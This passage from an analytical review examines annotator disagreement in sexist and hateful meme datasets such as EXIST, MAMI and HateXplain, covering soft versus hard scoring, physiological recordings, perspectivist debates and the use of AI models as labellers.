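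The definition is also easy to misread. Munisamy and colleagues describe "judgemental" as implicit or ironic sexism, although the organisers use it for memes that condemn sexism. Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, describe a sexist meme as one that shows a sexist situation or endorses sexist behaviour, which leaves out memes that criticise sexism. If researchers who entered the competition misread the categories, some crowd annotators probably did too. A three-to-three split on a feminist meme may therefore mean that annotators understood the question differently, not that they disagreed about the meme.

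### One tied meme under two scoring rules

Suppose three women and three men label a meme, and all the women call it sexist while all the men say it is not. Hard scoring requires more than three votes for one answer, so the organisers drop the meme, and a system's prediction for it doesn't affect the score. Soft scoring keeps the meme with a label of 50 percent sexist. Any other three-to-three split would produce the same soft label, so only the individual answers show that the annotators split by gender here.

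In the training set, 614 memes (313 in Spanish and 301 in English) have no hard label because their votes were tied. A hard label for the meme author's intention needs more than two votes, and Munisamy and colleagues count 835 memes, about one in five, without one.

Because the thresholds differ, a meme can be a tie on the first question yet have a hard label of "not sexist" on the second. This happens, for example, when three annotators say "not sexist", two say "direct" and one says "judgemental".

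Competing teams have also handled ties differently in training. Carrillo-Casado and colleagues picked one of the two labels at random, while Chaviaras, Lymperaiou and Voulodimos (2026) left the tied memes out.

### How the soft score works

The organisers compare the predicted split of votes with the real one using ICM-Soft, a version of the Information Contrast Measure, in which an unusual answer carries more information than a common one. Predicting that at least one of six annotators will call a meme sexist is safe for almost any meme, while predicting that all six will is much bolder. A system's score rises when a bold prediction matches the annotators' votes and falls when it doesn't.

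For each label, the information in a share of votes is −log₂ of the proportion of memes with a share at least that high. The organisers estimate this proportion from a normal distribution fitted to the votes. The score for one meme is:

score = 2 × information in the prediction + 2 × information in the votes − 3 × information in the two combined

The combined version takes the higher of the predicted and actual shares for each label. If the prediction is exactly right, all three amounts are equal and the score equals the information in the votes.

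If the average meme gets half its votes for "sexist", with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, then half of all memes have at least the tied meme's 50 percent share for "sexist", and half have at least 50 percent for "not sexist". Each label contributes −log₂(0.5) = 1, so the information in the tied meme's votes is 2.

| Predicted share for "sexist" | Information in the prediction | Information in the two combined | Score |
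|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 67% | 2.28 | 2.79 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 4.46 | 5.39 | −3.2 |

When three of six annotators label a meme sexist, a system that gives that label a probability of 100 percent is penalized heavily. Even a prediction of 67 percent, only one vote away from the real split, loses most of the available points.

The organisers rescale the average score so that perfect predictions get 1 and an empty answer gets 0. A score of 0.5 therefore does not correspond to guessing, and a system can do fairly well without using the memes. If the votes followed the normal distribution exactly, predicting the average split for every meme would score about 0.40 on whether a meme is sexist. Munisamy and colleagues give 0.28 for the same strategy on the author's intention.

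### The best scores from 2024 to 2026

The test memes and their labels appear to have stayed the same for all three years, so the scores can be compared. The 2025 results come from *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025). Its summary tables do not match the full leaderboards in places, so the table below follows the leaderboards.

| Soft score for | Best in 2024 | Best in 2025 | 2026 |
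|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not | 0.453 (Victor-UNED) | 0.511 (TrankilTwice) | 0.537 (AI Wizards, fourth place) |
| Author's intention | 0.368 (Victor-UNED) | 0.326 (UMUTeam) | 0.429 (AI Wizards, fourth place) |
| Type of sexism | 0.246 (ROCurve) | 0.247 (UMUTeam) | 0.347 (AI Wizards, first place) |

On the first question, the 2024 winner scored only about 0.05 above what a system could get by always predicting the average split. On intention, the 2025 winner was similarly close to the 0.28 that Munisamy and colleagues report. Progress was clearer in 2026, when the fourth-placed system beat the 2025 winner on both questions.

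Part of that improvement may come from the larger number of attempts. Five systems competed for the soft score on intention in 2025, compared with 118 in 2026, and the best of 118 attempts will usually beat the best of five even if the methods are no better. Munisamy and colleagues came 40th in 2026 with 0.323, almost the same as the winning score in 2025.

Different systems win under hard scoring. In 2024, GPT-4 was best at predicting whether a meme is sexist, with an F1 of 0.764 for the sexist memes, though it had not been trained on the EXIST memes. In 2025, a team using Claude 3.7 won with 0.781. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Answering "sexist" every time would give an F1 of 0.682, so these scores are less impressive than they look.

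The AI Wizards system, which Fasulo and colleagues designed to predict how annotators would split, came fourth on the soft score for the first question but fourteenth on the hard score. The two rankings can differ because a system that estimates the split well can still pick the minority label when the vote is close. A system can also pick the majority label correctly but be far too confident about it.

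### Does training on soft labels help?

The clearest test on memes comes from Munisamy and colleagues. They trained the same language model to predict the author's intention from each meme's text, changing only the training objective. One version learned to choose the hard label, another to match the soft label, and a third to do both. The researchers tested each version on 598 memes held back from training.

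| Training target | Soft score | Average F1 on hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.142 | 0.348 |
| Soft labels | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| Both | 0.315 | 0.354 |

Training on soft labels more than doubled the soft score but lowered the hard score. Training on both kinds of label gave the best result on each measure, but F1 rose only from 0.348 with hard labels alone to 0.354, a gain too small to mean much in a single run.

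The comparison probably exaggerates how much keeping every answer improves the soft score. The hard-label version had about a fifth fewer training examples because it could not use memes without a hard label. It also gave extra weight to judgemental memes because they are rare. The extra weight helps a system find these memes, but it also makes the system overestimate how many annotators will choose "judgemental", which worsens its soft score. A fairer test would train both versions on the same memes without the extra weight.

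Training on soft labels did not make the model's probabilities accurate either. When Munisamy and colleagues made the predictions of their chosen version more extreme, its soft score rose slightly, from 0.317 to 0.326, so the original predictions had been somewhat underconfident.

The competition results are weaker evidence because the teams changed several things at once. Fasulo and colleagues trained a small network on soft labels, but the network's input for each meme came from Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns images and text into lists of numbers. The better scores in 2026 could be due as much to Google's model as to the soft labels. Chance also affects the ranking. Two of the team's three systems differed only in their random starting point, yet their hard scores for intention on the team's own test memes were 0.54 and 0.46.

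In 2024, the Victor-UNED team tried to predict which memes would divide annotators and passed those memes to models with more training. This raised its soft score for identifying the author's intention from 0.287 to 0.368, but the simpler system scored slightly higher on whether a meme is sexist (0.453 against 0.450). Predicting disagreement may help more when there are three possible answers, as there are for intention, but one team's results aren't enough to establish that.

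### Do annotators' traits help?

Carrillo-Casado and colleagues trained a separate model on the answers of each of eight groups: men, women, the three age bands, two levels of education and White annotators. They used only the text of the memes and tested the models on 809 memes they had set aside. Each model alone had an F1 between 0.57 and 0.68, about the same as the two ordinary models they started from (0.64 and 0.66). A weighted combination of all eight reached 0.73.

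The researchers credit the annotators' perspectives for the improvement, but combining eight models usually helps even if all eight learned from the same labels, because their separate mistakes partly cancel out. They did not test a combination of eight models trained on the same labels. They had also tuned the settings of their eight models, while the two ordinary models used default settings. The combined system still performed well on the official test, placing fourth with an F1 of 0.72, so the gain seems real, but its cause is uncertain.

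Another reason to expect little from gender and age is that every EXIST panel has the same mix of both, so these traits alone cannot explain why annotators split three to three on one meme and all agreed on another. They could help only if a model learned which memes women and men, or younger and older people, read differently. Ethnicity, education and country vary from panel to panel and might be more useful. MMICI, another team that used annotators' traits on memes in 2024, did not submit a version without them, so its results don't show whether the traits helped.

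For tweets, the evidence is more favourable but inconsistent. Plaza and colleagues report that the few teams that used demographic information in 2024 improved at naming the type of sexism. One of them, NYCU-NLP, won the soft ranking for all three tweet tasks, but it had also expanded its training data by translating tweets. In 2025 it used annotators' traits again and came only 22nd on the soft score for types of sexism.

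### Do models make more mistakes on contested memes?

We would expect more errors on contested memes simply because their gold labels are less reliable. Suppose 60 percent of people would call a meme sexist, and a system always gives the answer most people would give. Six randomly chosen annotators would tie 28 percent of the time. When they didn't tie, their majority would contradict the system 25 percent of the time. If 90 percent of people would call the meme sexist, the majority would contradict the system in about 0.1 percent of cases without a tie.

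Fersini and colleagues found that models' errors on MAMITA were unrelated to annotators' disagreement, probably because the models made so many other mistakes that the effect of unreliable labels was hard to see. Models also struggled with the memes in MAMI's test set on which annotators agreed unanimously.

The EXIST results fit this explanation. Plaza and colleagues measure annotator disagreement on a scale that appears to run from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for a tie. The average was 0.585 for the test memes and 0.547 for the test tweets, so annotators disagreed almost as much on tweets as on memes. Yet the best soft score in 2025 was 0.511 for memes and 0.670 for tweets, a gap that disagreement can explain little of. Plaza and colleagues attribute it to software misreading text in the images and missing sarcasm and cultural references.

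Some errors on memes with unanimous labels show the same weakness. One Spanish meme is about not wanting to get up, then remembering that "you are an empowered and independent woman". All six annotators labelled it not sexist, but Munisamy and colleagues' model gave that answer a probability of only 22 percent. The model had no access to the picture, and may have reacted to words that often appear in memes mocking feminists.

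As models improve, such errors should become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes should involve contested memes. Hard scoring would not count many of these mistakes because it leaves out memes with tied votes.

### Recording eyes, hearts and brains

Arcos and colleagues tried to get around the disagreement by measuring how people's bodies respond to memes. They showed the 3,984 training memes to 16 people, eight in each of two experiments. In one, glasses tracked the viewers' eyes, and in the other, a headset with 16 electrodes recorded the electrical activity of their brains (EEG). A watch measured heart rate in both. About two people saw each meme in each experiment, which produced 15,496 recordings.

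The organisers added these recordings to the 2026 dataset. According to EXIST 2026, the viewers also rated their mood before each session and answered 24 questions about their style of thinking.

On average, viewers fixed their gaze about 40 times on memes that were not sexist, 44 times on directly sexist ones and 50 times on judgemental ones. Heart rate did not differ significantly.

Arcos and colleagues then tested whether the recordings could help software recognise sexist memes. They used AUC, the probability that the software ranks a randomly chosen sexist meme above a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing would score 0.5. A model using only the EEG scored 0.717, slightly better than one using only the meme's text (0.704). A model using the text and a description written by a vision-language model scored 0.768, and adding all the recordings raised this to 0.794.

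The benefit was less consistent for the other questions. AUC rose from 0.628 to 0.655 for the author's intention, but only from 0.782 to 0.784 for the type of sexism, well within the variation between test runs. The paper emphasises a 26 percent improvement on "misogyny and non-sexual violence", where F1 rose from 0.259 to 0.327, but that category has very few memes and its F1 varied a lot between runs.

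### Is a bodily reaction more objective than a label?

Arcos and colleagues argue that these reactions are a more objective signal than people's conscious judgements. Researchers can measure a pupil or a brain wave without asking for an opinion, but someone still has to decide which reactions indicate sexism. Arcos and colleagues did this by training and scoring their model on the EXIST annotators' majority labels. If four of six annotators called a meme sexist, the model was counted as correct when it agreed with the four. Tied memes, where an independent signal would be most valuable, have no majority label to score the model against.

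The sensor recordings come from a separate group of viewers, not from the annotators who disagreed. These viewers saw the memes after the crowd annotators had labelled them, although Munisamy et al. and Chaviaras et al. both describe the sensors as worn by annotators. The viewers' reactions therefore cannot show what an annotator felt before voting "not sexist".

The reactions may also not be specific to sexism. Viewers looked longest at judgemental memes, which suggests that eye movements partly reflect how much effort a meme takes to understand. Arcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for how complicated the pictures and texts were, and a wordy meme needs more fixations whatever its subject.

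Fasulo and colleagues tested the EEG data separately and found almost no differences between kinds of meme. They reduced 80 measurements of brain activity to 21 combinations, whose averages did not differ significantly between sexist and harmless memes (p = 0.61) or between types of sexism. The averages did differ significantly between direct and judgemental memes, but this difference accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation. None of the 80 measurements was significant by itself after a correction for testing so many.

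This doesn't necessarily contradict the AUC of 0.717. Fasulo and colleagues looked only for differences in averages, while Arcos and colleagues' model could learn more complicated patterns. The data may have differed too, since Fasulo and colleagues analysed 15,477 recordings and Arcos and colleagues describe only 7,714 with EEG. But the simple differences in brain activity that Arcos and colleagues report are now doubtful. Their maps mark every difference with p below 0.05, and about four of 80 independent measurements would pass that threshold by chance. Fasulo and colleagues did not test heart rate or eye movements.

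Even if the recordings contain useful information, asking the viewers for their opinion might have provided more. By the beta estimate used above for unanimous memes, one new person's answer of "sexist" or "not sexist" would match the annotators' majority about 72 percent of the time. That gives an AUC of about 0.72, the same as the EEG of about two viewers. Two people's answers would give about 0.80, as good as the full model with every recording. This assumes the viewers would judge memes much as the annotators did, which may be wrong because the viewers were all in their 20s and 30s.

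Researchers could test whether the recordings add anything by asking each viewer for a verdict and comparing two models, one given only the verdicts and the other given the recordings as well. They could score both models on soft labels so that the tied memes count. If the second model predicted the splits better, the recordings would contain information about disagreement that the verdicts don't.

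## Should disagreement be settled or preserved?

Most researchers who collect hate speech labels settle disagreements before they publish. Wang and colleagues counted the main methods in *Web(er) of Hate*, their 2025 survey of 135 datasets of hateful text.

| What researchers did when annotators disagreed | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Took a simple majority vote | 48 |
| Brought in further annotators | 27 |
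| Discarded the item | 9 |
| Held a meeting | 8 |

Facebook AI combined three of these methods for the Hateful Memes Challenge, using majority vote, then experts, then discarding whatever still divided the experts.

Majority vote assumes that a single correct answer exists and that most annotators will find it. Readers often cannot judge whether the annotators were likely to do so, because 78 of the 135 datasets give no information about them. Only three give the annotators' political leanings. Wang and colleagues consider meetings more robust than votes, presumably because people have to give their reasons, although a confident speaker can also persuade the others. Meetings took place at some stage for 24 datasets, but only ten research teams mention refining their guidelines as a result.

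### The case for one answer

A platform has to make one decision about each meme, such as removing it, leaving it up, adding a warning or showing it to fewer people. If that decision depended on the reviewer's personal views, the platform could punish one user and ignore another who posted the same meme. With a written rule, users can find out in advance what the platform forbids and can argue that the rule is wrong.

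Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive guidelines, which tell annotators to apply one standard whether or not they agree with it, from descriptive guidelines, which ask for each annotator's own view. A platform needs prescriptive labels to train software that enforces its policy, while a researcher studying public opinion needs descriptive ones.

Under prescriptive guidelines, a disagreement means that an annotator misapplied the standard or that the standard is unclear, and researchers can fix either problem. Röttger and colleagues found in an experiment that detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement, but a short definition did not. The posts that divided annotators given only the short definition did not differ systematically from those that divided annotators giving personal views, so the short-definition group probably relied on their own opinions too.

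The Hateful Memes Challenge is clearly prescriptive, while the crowd labels in the first Milano-Bicocca dataset are descriptive. MAMI is in between. Its annotators received a definition, but when the competing systems exposed possible benevolent sexism, the organisers defended the labels as a reflection of what most people think. Röttger and colleagues warn against this middle ground because the resulting labels neither apply one standard consistently nor measure opinion properly. EXIST has a similar problem, since a dissenting vote may be an opinion or a misreading of its definition.

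Some disagreement is simply error, as both *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) and *Perspectivist Approaches to Natural Language Processing* (Frenda and colleagues, 2024) acknowledge. A dataset that keeps every answer therefore includes careless ones.

Researchers can look for careless annotators without removing everyone who disagrees with the majority. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) suggest including some items on which nobody could reasonably disagree, or repeating items to check whether annotators answer consistently. Repeating items won't catch someone who misreads the definition the same way every time.

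### The case for keeping the answers

Perspectivism is the view that annotators' differing labels carry information and should be kept. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) describes a weak and a strong version. Weak perspectivists collect labels from many people but still produce a gold label from them. Strong perspectivists also want the software's output to reflect the different labels, for example by predicting separately how women and men would label a meme.

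Strong perspectivists can still believe that some questions have correct answers. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which applies strong perspectivism to political images, accepts that factual questions do. Whether a meme shows a woman in a kitchen is a factual question, but whether it demeans her is not clearly one.

The main argument for perspectivism is that a majority vote can override the people under attack. Fleisig and colleagues point out that researchers use "bias" in two senses. An annotator is statistically biased if her answers are far from the average, and socially biased if she is prejudiced. Suppose one woman and four men label a meme, and only she recognises a phrase that men have used to harass her. Her answer is the statistical outlier, even though it is better informed than the average. A quality check that removed annotators for disagreeing too often could remove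 her.

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked for lost minority views in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowd annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 950 of the test posts. On 405 of these (43 percent), they were divided only between "hateful" and "offensive", so all three thought the post was harmful but disagreed about how harmful it was.

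The annotators had also highlighted the words that led to their labels. In 58 percent of the pairs who labeled these posts differently, at least half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. This suggests that they noticed the same thing and had different thresholds for hate. The overlap is not conclusive, because even a careless annotator would probably highlight an obvious slur.

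Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three versions of a language model: one on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. All three matched the gold label on at least 80 percent of the unanimous posts but on only 55 to 58 percent of the contested ones. The researchers conclude that better training cannot recover the information lost in the majority vote.

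Their test can't establish this, because it counted predictions that matched the outvoted annotator as wrong. Fleisig and colleagues describe this as a common problem in perspectivist research, which still mostly scores models against majority labels. The models' confidence is more informative. The version trained on majority labels was 71 percent confident on average when it was wrong about posts that annotators split between "hateful" and "offensive", compared with 65 percent for soft labels and 50 percent for separate outputs. Keeping the annotators' answers made the models less confident on disputed posts, which would help a platform decide which posts to send to a moderator.

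Disagreement can also reveal that a rule is unclear. If annotators split on memes that praise women as cooks, the guidelines probably need a sentence about benevolent sexism. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guideline an annotator relied on for each label. Researchers could then tell whether two annotators applied different guidelines or interpreted the same one differently, and anyone who disagreed with a gold label would know which guideline to challenge.

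The purpose of the labels matters too. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit had certain features or whether it broke a dress code that banned those features. People were less willing to say it broke the code. Annotators may likewise be more willing to say a meme shows women as servants than to say it breaks a rule against misogyny, especially if they think someone will be punished.

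Even if a dataset keeps every answer, a small panel gives only a rough estimate of what a wider population thinks. If six randomly chosen people split three to three, the share of the population that would call the meme sexist could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 88 percent. An even split among a hundred people would narrow the range to about 40 to 60 percent, but labelling MAMI's 11,000 memes with panels of that size would take 1.1 million answers instead of 33,000.

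### Is sexism a matter of opinion?

The distinction *Subjective Isms?* draws between hate and offence is also an objection to perspectivism. On this account, the stereotypes that make a message sexist belong to a whole culture, and researchers can study and catalogue them whether or not a particular annotator believes them. An annotator who sees nothing wrong with a joke about women belonging in the kitchen is reporting that it doesn't offend him, which is not evidence that the joke isn't sexist. Counting his answer as an equally valid perspective would let people who accept a stereotype help decide whether it is one.

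The paper also attributes some disagreement to differences in annotators' competence. It draws on standpoint theory, which holds that people best understand the kinds of discrimination they have experienced. If women who have experienced misogyny disagree with a majority who haven't, their dissent deserves more attention than a majority vote would give it. According to the paper, even thorough guidelines cannot replace that experience. The high agreement that Röttger and colleagues got with detailed guidelines doesn't refute this, because annotators who agree closely can still all miss the same insult.

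A perspectivist can accept that some answers are wrong. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which annotators could reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". They want researchers to state the limits of reasonable disagreement so that others can contest them. For hate speech, people often disagree about the limits themselves.

Calling sexism cultural also leaves open whose culture should decide the label. The American and Indian majorities in Multi3Hate gave opposite labels to about a third of the memes, though most of those memes were not about women. *Subjective Isms?* concedes that norms have unclear boundaries and that recruiting annotators who would recognise every case is probably impossible.

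The objection is strongest against the view that no sincere answer can be wrong. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) comes close to this view by treating each annotation as a valid expression of a person's perspective rather than a possible error. The objection is much weaker against keeping the answers to learn which annotators noticed what. The two sides overlap. Zeerak Talat co-wrote both *Subjective Isms?* and *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, and both papers treat lived experience as a form of expertise and reject the idea that every vote should always count equally.

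*Subjective Isms?* recommends asking about hate and offence separately. For a meme dataset, annotators could say whether each meme uses a stereotype about women and, regardless of their answer, rate how offensive they find it. In MAMITA, annotators rated intensity only for memes they had called misogynous, so the dataset doesn't separate the two.

### One meme and four ways to label it

In a hypothetical example, 10 women and 30 men label a meme that puts "marry the girl who cooks like this" over a photograph of a roast dinner. Seven of the women (70 percent) and 12 of the men (40 percent) call it misogynous.

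Under prescriptive guidelines, the answer depends on whether the definition covers benevolent sexism. If it does, the 21 people who said no misapplied it. If the guidelines don't mention it, the split is a good reason to revise them. *Subjective Isms?* implies that the meme is sexist because it ties a woman's worth to cooking, and would be even if all 40 people had said no. A strong perspectivist would record that most women object and most men don't, which is accurate, but a moderator would still have to decide what to do.

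| Method | Label for this meme | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not misogynous (19 of 40 votes) | Every annotator equally, so men have three quarters of the say |
| Expert decision | Whatever the expert decides | The expert, and whoever chose the expert |
| Soft label | 0.48 misogynous | Every annotator equally, but whoever sets the threshold for removal makes the decision |
| Each woman's vote counts three times | Misogynous (33 of 60 weighted votes) | Women and men equally, as groups |

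Tripling the women's votes only makes up for the shortage of women on the panel. A panel of 30 women and 30 men with the same opinions would also give 33 votes out of 60, and only a weight above three would give women more say than men. Any weight above 1.5 changes the label here, so someone could reject the majority's answer because they believe women should have close to half of the say, without believing that women are better judges of misogyny.

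Fleisig and colleagues note that people differ in how well informed they are and in how much a decision affects them. They describe a range from "democratic" labelling, where everyone's vote counts equally, to "expert-driven" labelling, where only some people's views count, and ask researchers to choose a point on it openly. A community setting its own rules might count everyone equally, while researchers building a dataset to protect women from harassment have a reason to give women's answers more weight.

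Giving extra weight to the attacked group's answers requires someone to decide which group the meme attacks. This is easy for the roast dinner but harder for a meme about Muslim women, which could be attacking women, Muslims or only Muslim women. The weighting also treats the group as having one opinion, although three of the ten women disagreed with the other seven. It doesn't always make moderation stricter. In *ModelCitizens*, people outside the group rated posts about women as more toxic than women did, so giving women's answers more weight would have lowered the ratings.

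A model can estimate how members of a targeted group would rate a text when few of them are among the annotators. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) built a model that predicts which group a text targets and how individual annotators would rate it, then combines these to predict that group's ratings. It was 22 percent better than their baseline at predicting individual ratings and 33 percent better at predicting how much annotators' ratings varied. But predicted ratings may differ from the ratings women would actually give, and if the model misidentified the target, it would give extra weight to the wrong people's views.

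Both weighting and this kind of model require some information about the annotators. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found that questions about people's experiences online can replace some demographic questions, which helps protect privacy. Recruiting more people from attacked groups also repeatedly exposes them to insults about themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting them, but only with fair pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental health support.

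Another option is to have no common label and filter memes for each user, as *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* proposes for content moderation. A woman who objects to the roast dinner meme would not see it, while her brother would. This works well if the harm is that she finds the meme unpleasant, but not if the harm is that it encourages her brother to expect a wife who cooks, because he would still see it.

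The case for settling disagreement is strong in moderation decisions, because a platform has to act and its users deserve to know the rule. In a dataset, researchers can publish the gold label alongside the individual votes. Others can then use those votes, which can't be recovered from a single label, to calculate a majority, a soft label or a weighted vote.

### When AI models do the voting

Some researchers now have AI models label memes and keep the labels on which the models agree. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (Xing, Chai and colleagues, 2026) used this method to build M3, a dataset of memes from X, Weibo and 4chan and the posts they appeared in. Three fairly small vision-language models labelled each meme as hateful or normal, and the researchers accepted unanimous labels automatically. A person reviewed the other memes with the models' answers on screen, and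 the researchers excluded any that remained ambiguous.

This left 3,179 memes. Three graduates then voted for or against the proposed annotations, and 2,455 memes had enough support to stay in the dataset. The 724 rejected memes were 23 percent of the total, but the graduates also judged the type of hate and a written explanation, so some rejections may have been unrelated to the hateful or normal label.

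The procedure hides human disagreement in two ways. If three models labeled the roast dinner meme normal, it could enter the dataset as harmless without anyone learning that most women on a panel would object. If the models disagreed and the reviewers found the meme ambiguous, it would be removed. The paper doesn't report how many memes were removed for this reason.

Xing and colleagues checked 200 memes to which the models had all given the same label. All three graduates supported the label for 181 of them, two supported it for 16, and one supported it for three. A majority therefore supported the label for 98.5 percent of the memes, which is good evidence that few of these labels were absurd.

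It is weaker evidence that people would have chosen the same labels themselves. The graduates voted on an answer that was already in front of them, and accepting a plausible answer is easier than producing one. The reported agreement between them, 93.7 percent, is the share of pairs of votes that matched. Because they voted in favour 96.3 percent of the time, chance agreement is already 92.9 percent:

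kappa = (0.937 − 0.929) / (1 − 0.929) = 0.10

The graduates agreed that nearly all the labels were acceptable but rarely agreed on which ones were wrong. Of the 19 memes that drew any objection, 16 had only one objector. A better check would be to have a mixed panel label the memes without seeing the models' answers.

Agreement among models may also reflect similar training more than consensus among people. Most of the models that Bui and colleagues tested, for example, leaned towards American annotators' labels. If three models all missed the same kind of content, their labels would match and those memes would not be sent to a reviewer.

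Labels chosen by models can distort later tests as well. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was one of the three models that labelled M3. When Xing and colleagues tested eight models on M3, Qwen had the highest accuracy, at 86.5 percent when given both meme and post. Gemini-3, a newer model, scored 73.4 percent. Gemini-3 missed many hateful memes, but Qwen also had an advantage because it had helped choose the labels used to score the models.

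In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026), a model also settles the disagreements. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout each labelled Arabic memes for 23 propaganda techniques, and Gemini-3-Pro merged their labels, resolving differences and adding techniques it identified as missing. As a check, two experienced people labelled about 150 of the memes, and the researchers report an agreement (AC1) of 0.77 between the people's labels and the models'. Because the researchers combined the two people's labels before making this comparison, the figure can't show whether the models disagreed with people more than people disagreed with each other. AC1 also tends to be high when one answer is much more common than the other, and most memes probably lack most of the 23 techniques.

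Kmainasi and colleagues also tried training a model without human labels. They pooled 21,986 memes from MAMI and two other datasets and had the model answer five times for each meme, with different amounts of randomness. They kept 2,000 memes where its answers differed, then trained it to give its most frequent answer to each. Its F1 score on Arabic propaganda rose from 0.597 to 0.612, but its score on the Hateful Memes Challenge fell from 0.80 to 0.79. Both changes come from single training runs and may be due to chance.

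This method takes a majority vote over five answers from a single model. The answers differ because of random sampling rather than differences in experience or belief between people, and training then teaches the model to answer more consistently. As the MAMI competition showed, the memes on which the model's answers differ are not necessarily the ones people disagree about.
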